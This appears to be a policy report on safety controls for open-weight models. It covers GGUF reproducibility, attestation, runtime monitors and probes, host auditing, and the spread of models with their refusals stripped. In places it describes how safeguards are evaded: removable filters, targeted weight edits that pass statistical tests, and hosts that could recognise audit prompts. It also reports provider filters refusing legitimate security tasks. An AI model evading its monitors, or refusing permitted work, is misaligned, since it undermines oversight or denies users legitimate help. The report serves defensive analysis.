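Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many popular GGUF files an outsider could reproduce bit for bit. They took the 200 repositories with the most downloads over 30 days, dropped two that contained no model weights, and chose one file from each of the rest, preferring Q4_K_M. They read only the start of each file, where GGUF keeps its settings, and checked for four things:

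- full-precision weights that anyone can download
- the version of the quantization software
- the calibration matrix, if the repackager used one
- the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings

None of the 198 had all four, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the software version or the build settings. Since no file could have supplied all four in its own metadata, Liu and Tsai also searched the download pages. Besides the 19 pages that gave a llama.cpp release, they found one that gave some of the build settings.

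The inputs are easier to get. The weights and any calibration matrix were available for 148 repositories. That count includes cases where the available weights were those of the parent model named on the page, which may be the wrong weights for a fine-tuned model. The count falls to 111 if the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight of bartowski's files, the Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions of four Qwen models. Bartowski had published the full-precision files and calibration matrices and had named the llama.cpp release, which is more than most repackagers do. Using that information, Liu and Tsai reproduced only one of the eight files.

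Two settings were missing. One was the recipe, meaning the number type that bartowski had chosen for each array. The download page doesn't give it, but a checker can copy it from the finished file. The other was an arithmetic setting in the compiler. The table shows how many arrays matched on x86 processors, the usual kind in PCs, and on an ARM processor, the kind in recent Macs:

| File | Arrays | Page information only, x86 | Both settings added, x86 | Both settings added, ARM |
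|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 141 | 141 |

With both settings, seven of the eight files matched completely on x86 and five on ARM. Recent llama.cpp releases already use the right arithmetic on x86, so only the recipe was missing there. Two other files on ARM each differed in a single array, where blocks of zeros had different codes but the same values. The file that never matched came from an older release, which tailors its code to the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds but did not find the one bartowski had used.

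Bartowski offers the smallest of these models in 23 formats. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of these files from the format's name alone, but they reproduced all 23 once they had the recipe. They also reproduced a Q4_K_M file of an IBM Granite model this way. All these files came from one unusually open repackager, so the trial shows that reproduction is possible with good records, but not whether it would work for a typical file.

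### Why the machine affects the file

Some processors can multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, rounding once at the end. Otherwise, the program rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and computes 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding it to 1.51 before subtracting gives a final answer of 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0029.

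The compiler decides which method the program uses, and the methods round slightly differently. When two scales are almost tied in llama.cpp's search, this difference can change which one it selects, and a different scale can change the codes of the weights in that block.

Liu and Tsai quantized a model with 1.5 billion parameters on an ARM machine and an x86 machine, using the default settings. Three of the four formats produced different files on the two machines. In the Q4_K_M files, 0.22 per cent of the weights differed, but neither version was noticeably better, with perplexities of 10.744 and 10.750. Repeating the quantization ten times on the same machine always gave the same file. When they turned off the combined step, all four formats matched across the two machines.

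In July 2026, a contributor proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September. The change is one of the easiest improvements to make to conversion software, since it lets people compare faithful copies without having to agree on what a model should refuse.

A checker could instead accept small differences as unintended, but a near match is much weaker evidence than an exact one. Liu and Tsai tested this too, and found that unintended differences are usually smaller than deliberate ones. But a checker who doesn't know which machine made the file has to tolerate changes to nearly 0.2 per cent of the weights, enough to hide about two million small edits in that 1.5-billion-parameter model. In another experiment, targeted edits changed the model's answer to a simple question without setting off any of three statistical tests.

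### What a complete record contains

To allow an exact match, a repackager would have to sign a record with at least the following:

| Item | Availability in the 198 repositories |
|---|---|
| Source weights and exact calibration matrix, with their hashes | Both obtainable for at most 148 |
| Number type of every array | In the published file |
| Tokenizer, chat template and other settings | In the published file |
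| llama.cpp release | On 19 download pages |
| Compiler settings and processor type | Partly, on one download page |

To check a converted file, a verifier needs the matrix that llama.cpp computed from the calibration text, not just the text itself. Liu and Tsai downloaded the text that bartowski had used for the smallest Qwen model and recomputed the matrix, but none of the 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about one part in 18,000, yet the differences changed 141 of the 335 arrays in the finished file.

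The record would cover the step from a 16-bit GGUF file to a quantized one. The earlier step, from the developer's files to 16-bit GGUF, seems easier to repeat. Liu and Tsai repeated it for one model and got an identical file, so a chain of checks could eventually run from the developer's signature to the file on the laptop.

Most users would never check a converted file themselves. In Liu and Tsai's proposal, independent rebuilders repeat the conversion and post signed results to a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A user's software would look up the file's hash there. If honest conversions always give the same result, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a file that doesn't match. A project called ggufpacker already packages the inputs and publishes such results for the files it makes.

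### Checking only part of a file

Rebuilding a whole model takes time and a large download, so a checker might prefer to rebuild a random sample of blocks. If someone has altered 1,000 of a file's 1,000,000 blocks, each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding an altered one. The chance that 3,000 checks all miss is about 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5 per cent, so the chance of finding at least one altered block is about 95 per cent.

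In general, for N blocks of which m are altered, the number of checks needed is roughly (N ÷ m) × ln(1/δ), where δ is the acceptable chance of missing them all. For δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3. The formula overstates the number when the checks cover much of the file, because a checker never needs to test the same block twice. The figures below allow for that:

| Altered blocks in 1,000,000 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
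|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 10 | about 259,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Spot checks are good at catching widespread changes but can easily miss a few carefully chosen ones, which are more worrying. Liu and Tsai give the example of a model with 7 billion parameters, which has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, a checker needs about 810,000 checks. The checker would probably also have to download all 14 gigabytes of the original, because an ordinary hash can only verify a whole file. Rebuilding everything would then make more sense.

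### Letting hardware vouch for the conversion

Liu and Tsai tested only llama.cpp's conversions on ordinary processors. AWQ and GPTQ conversions usually run on graphics processors, where repeated runs may not produce identical results. The alternative for those formats is hardware attestation, in which a secure part of the processor signs a statement about what it has done.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how this could work for quantization:

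1. The secure hardware starts a known conversion program and signs a statement identifying it.
2. The model's owner checks the statement and sends the weights in encrypted form.
3. The program quantizes the model and computes the hashes of the original and the result.
4. The hardware signs a statement linking the two hashes, and the program publishes it in a public log.

Nobody has to repeat the conversion, so it doesn't matter if another machine would produce slightly different numbers. The owner can also keep the original weights private.

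The drawback is that everyone has to trust the company that made the hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the job on several makers' systems, so that people can choose which statement to believe. The method can also be expensive. In their prototype's safety tests on a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B, generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on Amazon's secure machines, compared with $2.61 on similar ordinary machines and $0.12 on a graphics processor. The expense should matter less for a conversion, which generates no answers and happens only once, but they did not report its cost separately.

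The signed statement also has a gap, which Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*. Existing systems record which program the hardware loaded but not what happened while it ran, so an attacker who exploited a bug in the program could change the output after it loaded. Their software monitors the program's writes to memory and reports any interference. It made a decision tree 1.07 times slower and a small neural network 2.13 times slower, and they have not tested it on converting a language model.

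Both systems are research prototypes. *Atlas* (2025), a framework for recording a model's history with secure hardware, leaves an industry-wide standard and better coverage of AI chips to future work. For GGUF, it looks simpler to hold the arithmetic setting constant and keep better records than to move every conversion onto special machines.

### Faithful copies of bad inputs

A harmful model still passes verification if it is converted faithfully, whether the proof comes from repeating the conversion or from secure hardware. This includes models prepared to misbehave only after quantization.

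Badly chosen calibration data is harder to deal with, because the repackager usually supplies the matrix and nobody else can recompute it exactly. The matrix's hash shows that the rebuilder used the same matrix, but it doesn't prove that the matrix came from the text named on the download page. A looser comparison could help, since an honest recalculation differed by about one part in 18,000 and a matrix made from very different text would probably stand out. Somebody would still have to judge whether the text was a sensible choice.

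### Files that match but don't work

A perfect match can be of very little use to the user, since Patodiya exactly reproduced five Ollama files that were broken. All seven broken files in that study were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters. They ran at normal speed and gave no error. When Patodiya prompted one for a one-line function, it produced a fluent introduction and the function's heading but left out the code.

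Patodiya compared three quick ways of catching such files:

| Test | What it needs | Broken files caught | Main weakness |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 15 short programming tasks | About 30 seconds on a fast gaming card | 7 of 7 | Covers only Python |
| Perplexity compared with the 16-bit version | The 16-bit version | 5 of 5 measured | Threshold chosen after seeing the results |
| Repetitive or cut-off answers | Only the answers | 4 of 7 | Also flagged 6 other files |

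The perplexity test worked because the damage was so large. The five broken files had 27 to 5,700 times the perplexity of the 16-bit versions, while 4-bit versions of the same models stayed within about 5 per cent of the 16-bit figure. A file whose only damage was the loss of some refusals would pass easily.

The programming tasks also seem reliable for their purpose. Patodiya tested 66 files that had passed and found none as badly broken as the seven that failed. But healthy Qwen coding models always solve these tasks, and four of the seven failures came from that family, so the test may work less well on other models. Comparing a file with higher-precision versions of the same model also misses models that do badly at every precision. Eight more files solved at most 16 of 164 problems in full tests, and seven of them were versions of one small DeepSeek model.

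A failure can have a cause outside the weights. Two files from another publisher scored 5 and 6 out of 15 because they contained no chat template, and the engine had substituted a generic one. With the correct template, they scored 13 and 15. A tester should therefore run the file with the template and engine that users will have.

Patodiya recommends that registries run the perplexity check and the 15 tasks on each low-bit file before publishing it, and run all 164 tasks on borderline cases. If a file fails badly, the registry should make and test a calibrated version, or not offer the model at that size. Ollama's library was still serving the five files unchanged in October 2026, two months after the first test.

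llama.cpp already contains a small control of this kind. It refuses to produce its very lowest-bit formats without a calibration matrix, but its developers deliberately exempted the 2-bit and 3-bit formats that failed here. Extending the rule would have prevented some of these failures, since calibration at least partly rescued four of the five files that Patodiya rebuilt. It would also have blocked uncalibrated versions of a smaller Qwen model that work well. A warning that suggests calibration and a short test would avoid that problem, and it would leave the decision with the repackager.

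## What serving software can check while a model runs

A check inside the inference engine can catch harm that testers did not anticipate, because it runs on the prompts people actually send. Tests run before a model is published cover only the prompts that testers chose.

When a customer sends a request to a host running Qwen4, the host can act before the model reads the request, while the model processes it, as the engine chooses each word, and after the answer is finished. The laptop user's engine goes through the same stages, but only the user decides whether to check anything.

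### Before the model reads the request

A guard model can read the request first. If it labels the request unsafe, the host can refuse without running Qwen4 at all.

The guard adds computation and delay. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. Qwen4 uses 3 to 4 billion parameters per token, so a guard with 1 billion would add about a quarter to a third more computation for each token that both models read. The delay can be short. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports timings for several engines on a fast data-centre processor, where a model with 4 billion parameters began answering school mathematics problems after 0.015 seconds on vLLM and 0.088 seconds on Ollama. A guard of that size should take about as long to give a one-word verdict on a short request, and longer on a long document.

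A guard that reads only the request can miss harm that becomes clear in the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes guards that read the request and reply together to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers set them to refuse 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary conversations.

### The model's internal activity

An activation monitor uses the model's activations, which are numbers it computes anyway. The simplest kind is a probe like those in Q-realign, which multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a 27-billion-parameter model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. The model needs about 54 billion, so probing adds less than a thousandth of one per cent to the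 computation. In the paper's tests, probes resisted jailbreaks about as well as guard models, which need much more computation.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested a monitor on records of AI agents at work. The monitor detected 93.1 per cent of the harmful segments and flagged 5.44 per cent of the harmless sessions. It also located the harm within a session better than language models used as classifiers, and it used far less computing. That comparison favours the monitor somewhat, because the researchers had trained it for cyber misuse and the classifiers were general-purpose models.

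A 5 per cent false alarm rate is too high for automatic blocking. If 100 of 100,000 sessions were harmful, the monitor might catch 93 of them, but it would also flag about 5,400 harmless ones. A host could instead send the flagged sessions to a guard model, which would read about 5,500 sessions rather than 100,000.

A probe depends on the model weights it was trained with. After harmful fine-tuning of the kind Tan and colleagues studied, a probe built for the original model could miss much of what it was meant to detect. Quantization might also shift the activations, so a host should test the probe at the precision it serves. The probe in the example above would take less than half a megabyte at 16 bits per number. A repackager could easily include one in a GGUF file, though llama.cpp would need code to use it.

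### The choice of each word

The engine can add a watermark as it chooses tokens. In one common design, it uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to select half of the vocabulary at each step, then makes the tokens in that half slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can later count how many favoured tokens a text contains.

Ordinary text should contain about 50 per cent favoured tokens. The probability that a 200-token answer contains at least 130 of them (65 per cent) by chance is about 1 in 70,000. For a 40-token answer with at least 26, also 65 per cent, it is about 1 in 25. Short answers are therefore hard to identify. Answers with only one sensible wording, such as many lines of code, are also hard to identify because the engine has few alternatives to favour.

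A watermark takes little computing and doesn't delay the answer. It doesn't block anything, but it can help trace a harmful text to a service afterwards, unless someone has rewritten the text.

### The finished answer

An output filter checks the answer before the customer sees it. If the filter waits for the whole answer, the customer sees nothing until the model finishes. That takes about five and a half seconds for a 400-token answer at 72 tokens a second, the speed llama.cpp's developers measured for a small model. Checking the answer in pieces shortens the wait, but some harmful text may appear before the filter stops the rest.

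*CyberDualEval* (2026) tested seven closed models and three open-weight ones on a mixture of safe and risky security tasks. The provider's content filters and automatic switches to another model accounted for 5,586 of the closed models' 5,614 recorded refusals (99.5 per cent), which shows that nearly all of a closed model's refusals can come from the service around it. Five of the closed models completed none of the risky tasks, while the open-weight models completed 59 to 64 per cent.

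These controls also blocked legitimate work. The same five models refused every request for a working demonstration of a flaw, including 157 that the benchmark classed as safe, which were more than a quarter of all the safe tasks. The other two closed models completed 21.6 and 41.4 per cent of the risky tasks, so provider controls did not guarantee a safe result.

### Twenty mechanisms and who can defeat them

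In September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classified twenty ways of governing AI systems while they run. Ansari rated each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale:

1. **Currently deployable:** a major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.
2. **Near-term:** the technology exists but needs two or three years of integration.
3. **Requires research:** important parts are missing, and may take five to ten years.
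4. **Speculative:** the mechanism exists only as an academic idea.

The ratings are based mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with a lighter survey of Amazon's service. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five, and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

Fifteen of the twenty have a commercial foundation:

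| Purpose | Commercial foundation exists | Not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Counts of tokens used; counts of reasoning and cached tokens; records of the region that served a request; account identity and request logs | Classifying workloads; measuring energy per request |
| Verification | Signed tool calls; evaluation reports; records of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Proof from secure hardware; mathematical proof of a computation; a certificate for each answer |
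| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; limits on location; rate limits; permissions for agents; isolated tools; suspension of access | – |

The taxonomy's standard for "deployable" is lenient. For example, evaluation reporting meets it even though none of the providers signs its results, so an outsider has to trust the report. The taxonomy does not include watermarks.

Ansari then considered four kinds of adversary (developers, companies deploying a model, users, and people who fine-tune it), each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen mechanisms were adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability one and three against a high-capability one. Output filters were adequate only against a low-capability user or deployer.

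No mechanism was adequate against a state that deploys a model itself. Seventeen were inadequate, and three (secure hardware, signed tool calls and rate limits) offered partial protection. This is largely because most of the mechanisms depend on a provider's platform, which a state with its own machines doesn't have to use. Someone running Qwen4 on a laptop also avoids the platform completely.

Fine-tuning is a more limited threat to a host's controls. It can remove refusals from the model's weights, but separate filters, account limits and suspensions still work as long as the host controls the machines.

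### Checking which model a host serves

All of this assumes that the host is running the model it names. A host could save money by serving a smaller model or a 4-bit copy, and the customer sees only the answers.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identifies models by their answers to requests such as "Name a smell", with one word allowed. Different models tend to have different unusual favourites. Parikh first recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer, then scored a host's answers against every model:

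score = Σ log[(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the model gave that answer before, N is the number of times it was asked, and V is one more than the number of different answers across all the models. Suppose V is 20, and in eight trials each, one model said "petrichor" six times and another never did. The fractions are 6.1 ÷ 10 and 0.1 ÷ 10, so a single "petrichor" favours the first model by 61 to 1. With forty answers, the method picked the right model 92.5 per cent of the time.

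Parikh then tested 96 services offering 13 open models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many hosts. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 of the services matched the model they advertised. One that advertised Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared to be running Google's Gemma 4. Two of its three answers identified the model as Gemma 4, and the number of tokens it billed for three test messages matched Gemma's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official version but did not explain the token counts. Five days after OpenRouter reproduced the counts, the service was no longer listed there.

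Of the other three mismatches, one probably came from the right model with its reasoning turned off. The other two remained unexplained, including one from a service run by the model's own developer. A mismatch is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove fraud.

Billing records can also reveal hidden instructions, because hosts normally charge for every token the model reads. Parikh found that nineteen services billed more input tokens than other hosts of the same model for the same message, which suggests added text or a different chat template. But five closed models gave the current date even though their providers billed no extra tokens, so a normal bill doesn't rule out added instructions.

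### Checking the precision

Parikh's method cannot confirm a model's numerical precision, since a 4-bit copy may still resemble its original more than any other model. An auditor with the open weights can make a finer comparison. One way is to generate several answers to a prompt with the original model, add the host's answer, and rank them all by the probability the original model assigns them. If the host runs the same model, its answer should be equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If the host's answers rank mostly near one end over many prompts, that suggests a difference. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) applied this to a host secretly replacing Gemma 2 9B with a 4-bit copy.

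*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tests a served model by prompting it for random sequences. On a model with 4 billion parameters, every type of prompt could distinguish 4-bit from 16-bit serving. On smaller models, only some types could, and one apparent signal came only from answer length.

Such tests can also wrongly flag honest hosts. Parikh cites an experiment in which hidden instructions made the ranking test reject the correct model 53 per cent of the time. A dishonest host might recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor needs questions that look like ordinary traffic.

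*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the host give an auditor evidence of its computation on randomly chosen requests, without revealing the weights. The method assumes that a cheating host misbehaves on at least 10 per cent of requests. If each check were conclusive, 29 checks would give a 95 per cent chance of catching such a host. If the host cheated on only 1 per cent of requests, the auditor would need 299 checks for the same chance.

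### The same weights on different engines

Even honest hosts can get different behaviour from the same weights. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences between hosts in safety filters, quantization, speed and the length of text they accept, and concludes that knowing a model's name is not enough to know what a customer will get.

Pape and colleagues isolated the engine's contribution. They ran five models at 16 bits on the same hardware, always choosing the likeliest token, and applied the chat template separately so that no engine could substitute its own. Transformers, Hugging Face's standard library, served as the reference. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

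| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 90.8% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 90.5% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 90.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 90.5% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 90.8% |

Ollama runs models with llama.cpp, yet it scored 16 points lower than llama.cpp itself on the DeepSeek model. Pape and colleagues traced much of the gap to two of Ollama's default settings. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. It also penalised repeated words, which seems to have interfered with the model's step-by-step reasoning. Turning the penalty off raised the score by 11.7 points.

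Smaller differences remained after the researchers corrected such settings. Engines add numbers in different orders and round them differently, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. The engine then generates the rest of the answer from a different token.

The engine also affected safety. On JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak tests, the success rate of attacks against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks on every engine. The DeepSeek model is one of the distilled models with no documented safety training, so it may have been closer to the boundary between refusing and complying. Two models are too few to show how common the problem is.

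Anyone comparing two hosts must also allow for chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters gave unstable responses to 6.7 to 12 per cent of harmful prompts when only the random seed and sampling temperature changed. Pape and colleagues largely avoided this variation by always choosing the most likely token. A customer testing a live service should ask each question several times.

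Comparisons outside the laboratory tend to change several things at once. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) moved Llama 3 8B to a host that advertised higher precision. The model's score rose from 0.255 to 0.409 when the prompt included examples, but fell from 0.378 to 0.319 when it didn't. The comparison doesn't show whether the precision or the host's software caused these changes.

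Engines could easily display any penalty or extra marker they apply, and hosts could report the engine version and precision with each answer. Customers could then see when a host updates its software and repeat any safety tests, instead of discovering the change by accident.

### What a host can enforce

A host can combine these checks with knowledge of its customers. It can link requests to an account, notice patterns across conversations, slow a suspicious customer's requests and eventually suspend the account. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and Google keeps them for 90. More logging is not always better, because logs expose private conversations to the company and to anyone who breaks into its systems.

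llama.cpp could run the same filter or probe on a private machine, and it could write a log. But the owner controls the log and can switch off the check, and nobody else sees a warning. Ansari says that a model running alone on a consumer's computer has no shared monitoring at all.

### When the engine is the weak point

An engine also has bugs, and an attacker who takes it over could disable its filters or falsify its logs. Underhill reports in *DEF CON 34* (2026) that researchers presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp at a security conference in August 2026, including critical memory-handling faults. Another critical flaw, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, became public on 26 November. It could let an outsider crash a server or run code on it. According to ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026), newer builds are not affected, and the flaw was not on the US government's list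 of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

The danger is greater when strangers can reach the engine over the internet. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) describes a Mysterium VPN scan that found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2 per cent of which required a login. A broader count by the security firm Censys, reported in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026), found 267,915 exposed servers in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. Censys included automation tools and databases, so most of those servers were not inference engines. It also cautions that an exposed server isn't necessarily vulnerable.

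The evidence of intrusion is more direct for Ollama. The security firm Rapid7 examined 7,675 open Ollama servers on 10 November and found signs of outside access on 4,209 (54.8 per cent), according to *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 1,817 servers, the list of models included models loaded from an IP address rather than a domain name.

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, but it doesn't require a password. If the owner opens it to the internet, anyone can use the models, copy them or add new ones. A stranger who connects directly also bypasses any filter in the owner's chat application. Verifying a model file before installing it is of limited use if somebody can later load a different one.

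Ollama could require a password whenever an owner allows outside connections. This would protect the owner without anyone having to decide what the model may output. A host can also run its guard model and logs on separate machines, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the engine doesn't also gain control of the checks.

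## Whether users would keep the controls, and who would pay

People who run a model on their own computer can switch off nearly any check in the software, but most would need a reason to bother. A school setting up a homework assistant wants the model to refuse some requests, so it would keep the check. Many other people never look at the settings and just use the defaults. Some choose a model because it refuses nothing, and they would want the check gone.

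The school needs a control that works and documentation that explains what it blocks, so it hardly matters to the school that the control is removable.

A default control probably does the most good for people who would never have added one. They may have no other way to notice a problem. Han (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, found image models on Hugging Face that seemed harmless but produced unsafe pictures in systematic tests. Nobody knows how many people leave default settings alone. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026), a US radio station, notes that developers can't monitor what people ask models they run on their own computers.

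People who want to remove a control will do so. Casper and colleagues call removable filters trivial to disable, and many people don't have to disable anything because they can download a model whose safeguards someone else has removed. In tests described in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), unmodified open-weight models complied with 19.2 per cent of unsafe requests and modified ones with 74.1 per cent.

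Their reasons vary. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions police forces that might simulate terrorist attacks, and a developer of removal software who objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. These users object to refusals but may accept other controls. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF repositories, all advertising altered models, so people who look for such models have more reason than most to keep a malware scan.

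### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Image generators offer a precedent. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, together with a safety checker that blacked out explicit pictures. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what the checker did. After the generator finished a picture, a second model turned the picture into a list of numbers, v. The checker compared v with 17 stored lists, each representing a forbidden concept, c:

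similarity = (v · c) ÷ (‖v‖ ‖c‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. If the result exceeded the threshold for any concept, the user saw a black image. The checker lowered its thresholds if the picture also resembled any of three further concepts, all depictions of children. In a hypothetical example, a picture that scored 0.19 against a threshold of 0.20 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if it also resembled one of those three concepts and the threshold fell to 0.18.

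All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker let violence and gore through. It also missed some explicit pictures. It blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a swimming pool, but none when the researchers asked for Joe Biden or an unnamed man or woman instead.

The developers had added the checker only three days before the public release. They published the lists of numbers but not the words behind them, to spare users the explicit terms. As a result, someone building a drawing app for children could not have learned from the documentation that the checker ignored violence. Rando and colleagues argue that this kept other developers from judging the risks and adding stronger filters where they needed them.

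The checker was also optional. It ran after the generator had finished and changed none of the generator's parameters, so users could switch it off without losing anything else. It stopped many straightforward requests for explicit pictures, which was useful to people who left it on, but it barely hindered anyone determined to make such pictures.

More than two years later, *DiffGuard* (2024), which proposes a better checker, still called it the only open-source option made for this kind of image model. Many later tools seem to have lacked an effective filter. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested nine of the most popular image-editing apps on Hugging Face by giving each a picture of a clothed woman and a single plain request for a topless version. Seven complied. The test doesn't show whether the apps' makers had removed a filter or never included one.

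Hugging Face hosts these apps, so it could apply a control that their users can't remove. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether an app will produce such pictures, and ran it on apps on the site. This suggests the obstacle is no longer mainly technical.

Filtering the training data may have reduced sexual content more than the checker did. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) notes that people made less sexual material with the versions of Stable Diffusion whose developers had removed such images from the training data. Rando and colleagues had predicted that filtering the data would work better than any output filter. The comparison between versions is only a correlation, though, and people who wanted explicit pictures may have stayed with an older version.

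### How models without safeguards spread

Removing safeguards from text models has become routine. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026, searched Hugging Face for models uploaded between January 2024 and early March 2026 with their safeguards deliberately removed. An AI model sorted 17,727 candidates and identified 3,471 originals, 8,164 compressed copies of them and 547 merges. These figures are approximate because nobody checked a sample of the AI model's decisions by hand, and they cover only one hub.

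At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and most of these accounts published just one. Copying was much more concentrated. Three accounts published 4,205 of the compressed copies, or 52 per cent (2,905, 936 and 364 respectively). The average original had 2.4 copies.

The copies matter because they are the versions people can easily run. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used these models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. One family of models powered 30 per cent of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to a popular registry that let developers install it with a single command. Even people looking for a model without safeguards tend to take the most convenient one.

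10a Labs calls the copying stage the narrowest point in the supply chain and suggests that changes there would have more effect than action against the producers. That sounds like an argument for putting a safety check in the software those three accounts use. Most of the checks that this report has described would have made no difference, however, because an accurate copy of a model without refusals passes them:

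| Check | Result for an accurate copy of a model without refusals |
|---|---|
| Signature | Passes |
| Repeating the conversion | Passes |
| Comparing refusals with the source model's | Passes |
| Scan for malware or altered templates | Passes, unless someone has added something |
| Fixed minimum rate of refusals | Fails |

Only a fixed minimum would have stopped these copies. If all three accounts had adopted one, it would have covered 4,205 of the 12,182 models in the study, or about 35 per cent. The other 3,959 compressed copies came from more than a thousand other accounts, and the originals would have stayed online for anyone to convert.

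Two of the three accounts would also have had to give up most of their work to adopt a minimum. 10a Labs estimates that models without safeguards made up 80 per cent of one account's output and 74 per cent of the other's. The third account could have adopted a minimum and given up little, because few of the more than 26,000 models it publishes lack safeguards, but it made only 4 per cent of the copies.

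### Mirrors and replacement accounts

If the three accounts stopped anyway, and each copy had a 52 per cent chance of being one of theirs, a model with one copy would have a 52 per cent chance of losing it. The chance of losing every copy would be 27 per cent for a model with two copies and 14 per cent for a model with three. Popular models usually have more copies, so the check would affect them least. One producer's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies made by other accounts, an average of more than nine each.

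Something like this experiment has already happened. The largest account, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models after 10a Labs had collected its data. 10a Labs reports that downstream copies persist, but it doesn't count them or say who removed the account, so its study can't show how much the removal reduced supply. In early 2026, though, uploads to the hub ran at 879 to 1,077 models a month, so other people could have replaced the account's output in about a month. The account's semi-automatic process and its system for taking requests made it hard to replace, but another group could build both.

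Users can also move models to another site. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers had moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face by July, under uninformative names. Users also keep models in private archives. A December 2026 post on the Korean PyTorch forum describes a members-only, peer-to-peer collection of 33 models, 23 of them without refusals, whose files all matched the originals on Hugging Face.

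The Civitai case also shows that after the ban, a casual user would have had much more trouble finding one of the deleted models. Roughly nine in ten had not turned up on Hugging Face, and nobody could find the others there by searching for a person's name. Some of the missing models may be elsewhere.

So a narrow point is easier to influence than to control. A change there can affect people who take whatever is most convenient, at least for a while. The change works best when the people at that point want the safety control themselves, which is more likely for a malware scan than for a minimum rate of refusals. Alan Woodward, a security expert quoted by Stokel-Walker, similarly says that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the results to everyone is different.

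### Who bears the cost

| Party | Main costs of a control | Main gain |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer repackager | Computing time, judging doubtful replies, complaints | Reputation |
| Engine maintainers | Writing the check and keeping it working | Fewer faulty files in circulation |
| Model hub | Testing uploads, disputes with uploaders | Less pressure from politicians and business partners |
| Host | Extra computing, slower answers, lost customers | Business customers who need assurance |
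| User | Memory, delay, refusals of harmless requests | Safer answers |

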